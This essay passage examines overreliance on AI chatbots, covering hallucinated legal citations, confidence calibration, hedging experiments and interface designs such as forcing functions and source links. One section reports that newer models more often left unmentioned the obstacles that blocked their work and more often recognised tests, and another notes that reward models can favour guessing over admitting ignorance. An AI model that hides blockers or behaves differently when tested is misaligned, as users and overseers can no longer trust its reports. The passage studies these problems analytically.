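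A few cases show people failing to learn from their own mistakes. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that did not exist. After the other side pointed this out, the lawyer admitted "a serious error" in a reply that cited more fictitious cases. The appeal had 23 fake citations in total. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, reports a similar episode, in which the corrected brief also contained fakes. These lawyers had prompt, unmistakable feedback about the same task. But such stories make the news because they are ridiculous, and they don't show how many lawyers caught once do it again.

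Others may have learned to distrust only the chatbot that made the errors. A lawyer who concludes that ChatGPT invents cases might switch to a research tool designed for lawyers and stop worrying. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in such tools, although newer versions may do better. Of the 117 American lawyer cases for which Vaquill found a named tool, about 57 involved ChatGPT or another GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. These proportions are rough because most court decisions don't identify the tool, but they suggest that lawyers who avoid ChatGPT still need to look up the cases their tools cite.

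### Tasks that never reveal the error

Few people have an opponent with a motive to check their work. Some everyday tasks give quick feedback: a faulty spreadsheet formula returns an error message, a bad recipe produces a flat cake, and wrong directions lead to the wrong street. For other tasks, as Jones and colleagues point out, feedback comes late, as with advice about diet, careers or investments. Prompt feedback can also be inconclusive. Someone who sends out a cover letter written by a chatbot and gets no interview can't tell whether the letter was at fault or too many other people applied. Many questions about history, politics or family quarrels never get a definite answer.

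Users can also get feedback on some errors in a task and not on others. If a program crashes, the user knows immediately that something is wrong, but a program that runs smoothly may be storing customers' passwords where anyone can read them. A user who gets a summary of a long report may notice a garbled sentence, but won't notice a missing warning unless she reads the report.

Users notice some errors more easily than others, so they learn from a misleading sample. Suppose a man asks a chatbot 100 questions. Sixty are about recipes, routes and spreadsheets, and he discovers all three wrong answers. The other 40 are about his health and his pension, and he discovers none of the eight wrong answers. If he judges the chatbot by the 60 everyday questions, he will think it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, but on health and pensions it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. More experience of the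 same kind would only make him surer of the 5 per cent figure.

Feedback on rare errors also arrives slowly. Someone who asks ten questions a week, learns the truth about one answer in five, and uses a chatbot that is wrong 2 per cent of the time will discover an error about once every 25 weeks. At that rate, they would need nearly two years to see as many errors as Jones and colleagues showed their participants in four short conversations, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

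## Whether calibrated answers produce calibrated users

Users seldom find out which answers were wrong, so it would help if a chatbot marked the doubtful ones. This works only if the chatbot is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. A chatbot that gives 100 answers, each with 90 per cent confidence, is well calibrated if 90 of them are right and overconfident by 20 points if only 70 are.

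The usual summary measure is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a chatbot has a 20-point gap on one group of 100 answers, and gets 60 right out of another 100 that it gave with 60 per cent confidence, the second gap is zero and its expected calibration error is 10 points. The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident system can score as badly as an overconfident one.

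### Probabilities, wording and belief

"Confidence" can refer to the model's internal probabilities, the wording of its answer or the reader's belief, and these can differ widely. In an illustration by Steyvers and colleagues, a model gives option C on a multiple-choice question a probability of 46 per cent, then writes an explanation of why the answer is C. A reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 95 per cent.

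For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the model's probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescaled them to add up to 100 per cent. For short answers, such as a name, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Ordinary chatbot users don't see these probabilities. They could ask the chatbot how sure it is, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found this less accurate than using the probabilities.

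Sources disagree about how well calibrated the internal probabilities are. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Steyvers and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, were overconfident on multiple-choice questions, while a version of GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident about short trivia answers. All three were much better calibrated than the people reading their explanations.

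### Why models guess

A model's internal uncertainty doesn't help users if the model answers regardless. OpenAI's researchers compare models to students taking an exam. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing raises the expected score, however small the chance of being right.

Deducting points for wrong answers can discourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and no answer scores zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75 per cent. In general, a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is greater than *t*.

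The effect is large for the two OpenAI models compared in the first section, the older o4-mini, which almost always guessed, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half the questions. Their scores per 100 questions would be:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model leads only when mistakes are free. With even a one-point deduction, both models would have done better to decline every question.

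OpenAI's researchers want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards. They don't think adding more hallucination tests will be enough, presumably because a developer has little to gain from doing well on one test that doesn't reward guessing when it competes on a dozen that do.

Even that might not be enough, because training can also reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that reward models reproduce human raters' bias against hedging, so a model can get a higher reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. Using another language model as the grader can make the problem worse.

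Models in 2026 still guess, as three chatbots did when asked what "PGGB" stands for, but accuracy scores don't show how often. Claude Fable 5.2 failed to correctly answer a fifth of AA-Omniscience questions, and those failures could be mostly refusals, which mislead nobody, or mostly false answers.

Developers' own tests can also miss errors. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety tests, covers performance in cases that users had flagged. These cases have the advantage over trivia questions of coming from real use, but they leave out errors that users didn't notice, such as a wrong pension rule that nobody questioned.

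### What readers believe

In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated this likelihood. Thinking they knew the subject made little difference. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, people had a calibration error of about 29 points whether they rated their own knowledge of a topic above or below 50 per cent.

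Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions fairly evenly across the models' confidence levels, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a set, even with a sensible view of chatbots in general. This doesn't explain why readers were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, or why longer explanations made them more confident without making them better at it.

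Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why an explanation can sound more certain than the model's probabilities justify. One is that training on human preferences favours detailed, convincing explanations. The other is that once the model has written "The answer is C", the most probable continuation is text that supports C. If the second reason matters, a model that works through the problem before choosing an answer should produce less one-sided explanations.

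Steyvers and colleagues then tested whether better wording would help. Their second experiment varied both the length of answers and how sure the model sounded ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"), regardless of its internal probability. People believed answers less when the wording was less sure. The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "not sure" on a low-probability answer. In this subset, people's beliefs were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

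This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its probabilities. The hedges appeared on strong and weak answers alike, so participants had no reason to give them much weight. A consistent chatbot might have a larger effect once people learned that its hedges were informative.

Matching the wording to the model's probabilities helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own final answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose an answer after seeing the model's, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one.

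These participants could only pick another answer choice when they had doubts, but a parent who doubts an answer about a medicine can read the label. Calibrated wording is therefore most useful to people who can look the answer up, ask someone or put off the decision.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Hedging improved decisions in an experiment on medical questions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered the questions with or without help from a fictional search engine that appeared to use a language model. Some of its answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and others more generally ("It's not clear, but...").

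The first-person hedges made people less confident in the search engine, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the search engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Unlike the people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, they apparently had enough knowledge or information to do better when they rejected an answer.

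General hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters. That is plausible, since "It's not clear" can sound like a comment on the state of medical research, in which case the search engine's answer may still be the best anyone has. But one effect can be significant and another not even when they differ only slightly, so this pattern alone doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better.

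The results of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* support the broader finding that hedges reduce agreement, with correct statements as well as wrong ones.

### How much doubt a phrase conveys

These experiments count against the objection that people simply ignore expressions of uncertainty. Misreading them is a bigger problem. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers about obscure capital cities, similar phrases had quite different effects:

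| Opening | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

Eight more people relied on the answer when it opened with "pretty confident" than when it opened with "pretty sure", although the two phrases mean much the same thing. The figures are rough because there were only 25 participants. They also record whether people chose to rely on the answer or look it up, so 52 per cent does not mean that people thought the answer had a 52 per cent chance of being right.

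Few of the phrases produced a middling response. The chat models' most common hedge was "I'm not sure", which appeared about three times as often as "I'm not entirely sure". If a model opens with "I'm not sure" when its answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, nearly everyone will treat the answer as useless. That does little harm if they look up the correct one, but leaves them worse off if they guess.

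Percentages would avoid the ambiguity of "pretty sure". People can evidently use some kinds of rating, as the physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* did. But a percentage can still mislead if the model makes it up the same way as the rest of its answer.

### When hedges become noise

Hedges are less useful to readers when they are common, as GPT-4o's were in Japanese. If a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and hedges all 100, a hedged answer is 90 per cent likely to be right, which the reader would have assumed anyway. If it hedges only 30, including eight of the ten wrong answers, the hedged answers are right 73 per cent of the time and the others 97 per cent.

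Such a selective chatbot would still hedge 22 right answers, and the proportion of false alarms can grow as models improve. If a better model made only two errors in 100 answers and hedged 20 answers, including both errors, 18 of its 20 warnings would be false alarms. Frequent false alarms often lead operators to neglect automation, and chatbot users may similarly learn to skip over "I'm not sure".

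A chatbot could avoid this by hedging only when an error would matter, but often nothing in the conversation shows how the user will use the answer. A user who asks for a date, for example, might need it for a pub quiz or for a visa application.

### Average calibration and a single answer

Even perfect calibration can leave a user with no idea which answers to check. The bookkeeper in the earlier example has 1,000 expense entries, ten of them wrong. One AI system reports 99 per cent confidence in every entry. Another reports 99.8 per cent confidence in 900 entries, two of which are wrong, and 92 per cent in the remaining 100, eight of which are wrong. Both systems are well calibrated, but only the second shows her which 100 entries are worth checking.

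The second system is better at discrimination, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers need to report discrimination alongside calibration, because a system can be perfectly calibrated just by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The second system makes the eight errors among the 100 doubtful entries easier to find, but it doesn't identify them.

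An average can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 answers about cooking and 50 about pensions, all with 90 per cent confidence, and 49 of the cooking answers and 41 of the pension answers are right. Its overall accuracy matches its confidence, but on pensions it is right only 82 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident by 8 points. Someone who asks it only about pensions would be wrong to rely on a report that it is well calibrated.

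Some of the remaining errors may come with no sign of doubt. One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra almost never got a question right on a later try after failing on the first. If its wrong answers also agree with each other, this method would treat them as certain.

### Obstacles missing from a report

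Hedges and percentages apply to what a model writes, so they can't warn a user about something it leaves out. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

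For example, a manager might ask an agent to add up the sales of ten branches. One branch's file is missing, so the agent adds up the other nine and reports the total without mentioning the missing file. It could truthfully claim 99 per cent confidence in its sum of the nine figures, but the manager will still understate the company's sales because nothing in the report gives her a reason to look for the tenth. Skitka's students missed events for a similar reason when their automated aid failed to announce them.

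OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behaviour called "Blocker Deception". But the omissions can mislead people even if they aren't deliberate, and they may have the same cause as guessing. If a grader doesn't notice the missing file, a report that looks complete will score better than one that admits a gap.

The tests can't show how often this happens in ordinary work, and their results may be too favourable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore sees similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. If the model reports obstacles more carefully during tests, users will meet more omissions than the results suggest.

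When an agent reports some obstacles, users could become less likely to suspect that it is omitting others. Suppose ten out of 100 jobs run into an obstacle that leaves them incomplete. If the agent reports all ten, the user can safely assume that the other 90 are complete. If it reports only four, six of the remaining 96 are incomplete, and the four reports may have persuaded the user that the agent always discloses obstacles.

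OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Someone who uses the same model through another company's product may not have that protection unless that company adds similar instructions.

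## Which interface designs reduce overreliance

A company whose model can't flag every doubtful answer can still change how the interface presents answers. It can delay them, attach sources, put a warning above the chat or add a button that checks a claim. Any of these might reduce overreliance, but withholding every answer would too. A useful design therefore has to help people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones.

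Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong. If a design leads users to reject half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, they avoid five mistakes but lose nine good answers.

### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis, that interrupts a snap judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with a simulated AI that was right on three quarters of the questions. Their 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation.

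This table gives the share of answers that picked out the right ingredient. The paper reports the last two rows, and the first follows from them:

| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | about 72% | about 67% | about 40% |
| AI wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

When the AI was wrong, 48 per cent of people followed it with a forcing design, compared with 64 per cent with an ordinary one. But people also seem to have done about 5 points worse with the forcing design when the AI was right, which cancelled out most of the gain. That loss could be due to chance. If it is real, and the same effects held at other error rates, forcing would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following a wrong answer does much more harm than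 missing a right one.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the average ratings show less of a trade-off than this suggests. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people rated the forcing designs 3.62 and the ordinary ones 3.78, a difference that could be chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that participants who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but some of that correlation may arise just because trusting people follow the AI whatever the design.

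Cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. This is a drawback, because Ibrahim and colleagues describe people who don't enjoy it as more likely to overrely on AI.

Hinting at the answer is a milder way to make people think. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and photographs of jars of beans to count. Everyone answered first and then saw advice from GPT-4o. When the advice only implied its answer, people were better at sticking to their own judgment on both tasks, but they took significantly longer. Across the designs tested, people followed bad advice less often mostly because they followed any advice less often.

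Similar questions might help people check an agent's plan before it starts work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would change if a step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither. People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and they didn't reject more good ones. But their advantage was significant only over the "what if" group, not over people who answered no questions.

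An adjusted analysis in the same paper gives the opposite result, with the assumptions group less accurate than people who answered no questions. That analysis also reverses which tasks people did worse on, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome backwards. Either way, the experiment doesn't establish that questions about a plan are better than none. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted more faulty drafts than any other group.

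### Explanations and sources

An explanation gives the user something to check, but it also makes the answer look better supported. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with a prepared AI answer. To separate the effect of explanations from that of sources, they showed some answers with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

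| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

People often agreed with the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

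Users agreed with right answers most often when they saw both links and an explanation, but adding the explanation removed nearly all of the links' protection against wrong answers. If these effects held at other error rates, links alone would lead to more correct decisions than links with an explanation only when the AI was wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time. A designer with a fairly reliable model might therefore include both and accept that users will follow most of its mistakes.

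Kim and colleagues produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it usually wrote a convincing reply. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them decide well. The explanations for the wrong answers were plausible but did not help people decide well.

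Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. These contradictions made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but people still agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers that had them, compared with 83 per cent of those whose explanations were consistent.

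Links have a different weakness in that people seldom open them. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't, although the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The links were also unusually good, since the researchers had found them to be real, relevant and generally accurate. Bad sources can do harm, as when the dermatology physicians gave up right answers because a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

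More people read the evidence when it is in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims and could open the two source documents for each claim with a click in the same window. Of these people, 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. Participants accepted 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. The documents may explain much of this difference, but the study had no comparison group without them. Participants could also reject a verdict easily, by saying that the claim needed more research.

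That experiment also compared two kinds of written explanation, one justifying the verdict and one describing why the AI was uncertain. Neither significantly changed how often people followed right or wrong verdicts. But 83 per cent of people without a written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those with one. Some people evidently read the explanation instead of the documents.

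### Questions from the assistant

Assistants increasingly ask a question or two before they answer. This can reveal a detail the user omitted, such as how suddenly a headache began, but it may also change how carefully the user reads the answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Of the three plans it then proposed, one met all the stated requirements and the other two each broke one requirement, for example by taking two weeks when the lock had to be installed within a week.

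| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions increased acceptance of both correct and faulty plans, so they fail the test. But some of the extra acceptance was probably justified, because the assistant used the answers to tailor its plans. The other group got options chosen at random, and someone who rejects a faulty plan because she would rather fit the lock herself hasn't noticed the fault. Zheng and colleagues found that acceptance of the paragraph containing the fault rose from 57 to 66 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

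A comparison among the people who answered questions is more convincing. They accepted 60 per cent of plans with a fault in something the assistant had asked about, and 43 per cent of plans with a fault in something else. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who have answered a question feel understood and see less need to check. For example, a woman who said she would fit the lock herself sees that the plan respects her choice and doesn't notice the problem with the delivery date.

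Every participant got two faulty plans out of three, so the experiment leaves out the main benefit of asking questions, which is making fewer errors. A medical chatbot that asks about a headache may avoid more errors than its questions cause users to overlook.

### Warning labels

A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes appears with right and wrong answers alike, so users can't use it to tell which answers to doubt. It can help only by prompting them to look for errors themselves.

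Warnings sometimes help people judge when to rely on AI. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a warning made people better at detecting hallucinations without significantly lowering how true they thought the genuine content was. Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer improved people's decisions about when to follow the AI's advice on logic questions, but not when estimating the number of beans in a jar from a photograph. That may be because people can check a logical argument against the question, but can't easily check the AI's estimate against the photograph.

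In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner with a basic AI disclosure had no detectable effect on how they saw the chatbot. Banners warning about sycophancy made it seem less objective but had limited effect on its influence.

A label that varies from answer to answer could do better, but only if it is accurate. *When Should I Trust This?* showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Many answers carried a high or low confidence label unrelated to whether they were right. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low at 3.62. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. One wrong answer gave a starting dose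 of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

People can also misread a label. One person interviewed for the same paper thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer: "So I wouldn't need to do that". In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, although the study had only 52 participants and found no significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared. Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked vague, repeated notices and preferred specific advice such as "double-check for accuracy". They may not follow such advice, since adding the word "Verify" made no significant difference to Skitka's students.

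### Tools that check the answer

Liao and Sundar's experiment with a health assistant gave participants either a small warning icon, a button they could click to check the answer against evidence, a button they had to click before continuing, or none of these. According to McVerry, the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to check. Nearly half clicked when it was optional.

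People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the button may have less effect than this suggests. A good tool should also make people more willing to accept right answers, but the experiment couldn't measure that because it included only false ones.

In these experiments, people checked more when it took less effort. Kim and colleagues' participants opened links for about a quarter of the answers that had them, nearly half of Liao and Sundar's participants used the optional button, and 64 per cent of the fact-checkers opened every document. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the order is consistent with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. Effort also came up in the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, where people preferred quoted passages to bare links and one said she probably wouldn't check a source if she was in a rush.

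### Why a company might leave the friction out

A forced pause slows the user down on every answer, and most of the errors it prevents are ones the user would never have noticed. A company that adds a 30-second wait to its chatbot will probably lose users to one that doesn't. A company that tests new features by measuring user satisfaction may also adopt designs that increase overreliance. Zheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the assistant that asked them questions, although they read its plans less carefully.

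Unlike the other designs that reduce overreliance, sources are popular with users. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated answers with links as better justified and easier to act on, and they were more confident in their own final answers when links were included. This preference may be one reason chatbots commonly offer links and seldom impose delays.

Professional buyers might pay for friction, because they bear more of the consequences of errors. A law firm that has to explain an invented citation to a judge has a better reason to want a slower tool than someone looking for a recipe does. The firm can also require its staff to use a tool they find annoying, while the maker of a consumer app can't require anyone to use it.

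The evidence that buyers would pay more for a slower product is indirect, and none of it shows that a hospital or law firm has done so. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and 79 per cent said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 77 per cent for legal advice and 42 per cent for role-play and games. People solving mazes gave up credits to make checking easier. Both results suggest that people want help with checking, but not necessarily that they would accept delays. Most of the researchers who tested questions about AI plans work at Microsoft, so at least one large seller of business software thinks friction is worth studying.

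A buyer would also have to weigh the cost. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour gets 40 answers a day, a 30-second wait for each takes 20 minutes, or $100 of her time. If the wait applies only to the three answers she plans to cite in court, the cost falls to $7.50. Friction should be much easier to sell when it is limited to answers where a mistake would be expensive.

### What a designer can justify now

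Forced delays are hard to defend in a low-stakes chat about recipes or films. The answers are mostly right and the mistakes do little harm, so users would probably lose more by rejecting good answers than they would gain by catching bad ones. The best-supported feature is a source, preferably with the relevant passage quoted beside the claim. One clear notice when someone first uses the chatbot is reasonable, but repeating it under every answer has little benefit. However, users will also ask the same chatbot about a toddler's paracetamol dose. The interface should treat that question differently, for example by showing the dosing table from the label and asking the parent to compare it with the bottle.

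A medical tool can justify more friction, but it has to guard against physicians rejecting good advice as well as following bad advice. Asking physicians to commit to a diagnosis first would probably help them resist the tool's errors. It might also make them defend their own errors, and the dermatology physicians lost more right answers that way than by following CORA's errors. A sensible compromise is to interrupt the physician only when she and the tool disagree, and show her the guideline passage that bears on the difference. The trial with 72 physicians also gives some support for ratings for each recommendation. A hospital should test any design with right and wrong advice in roughly the proportions its staff will see, and count both the good advice they reject and the bad advice they follow.

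When an agent acts on its own, the user may have nothing to judge until it has finished. Asking her to approve every step protects her only weakly, because developers who use coding agents often approve actions without looking closely. The evidence for questions about the plan is too mixed to rely on. Limits on what the agent can do are easier to justify, because they work even if nobody is paying attention. The designer can give the agent a copy of the database, cap its spending, and ask for confirmation only before the few actions that can't be undone. If an email agent can move messages to the bin but can't empty it, the user has time to recover them even if she never read the plan.
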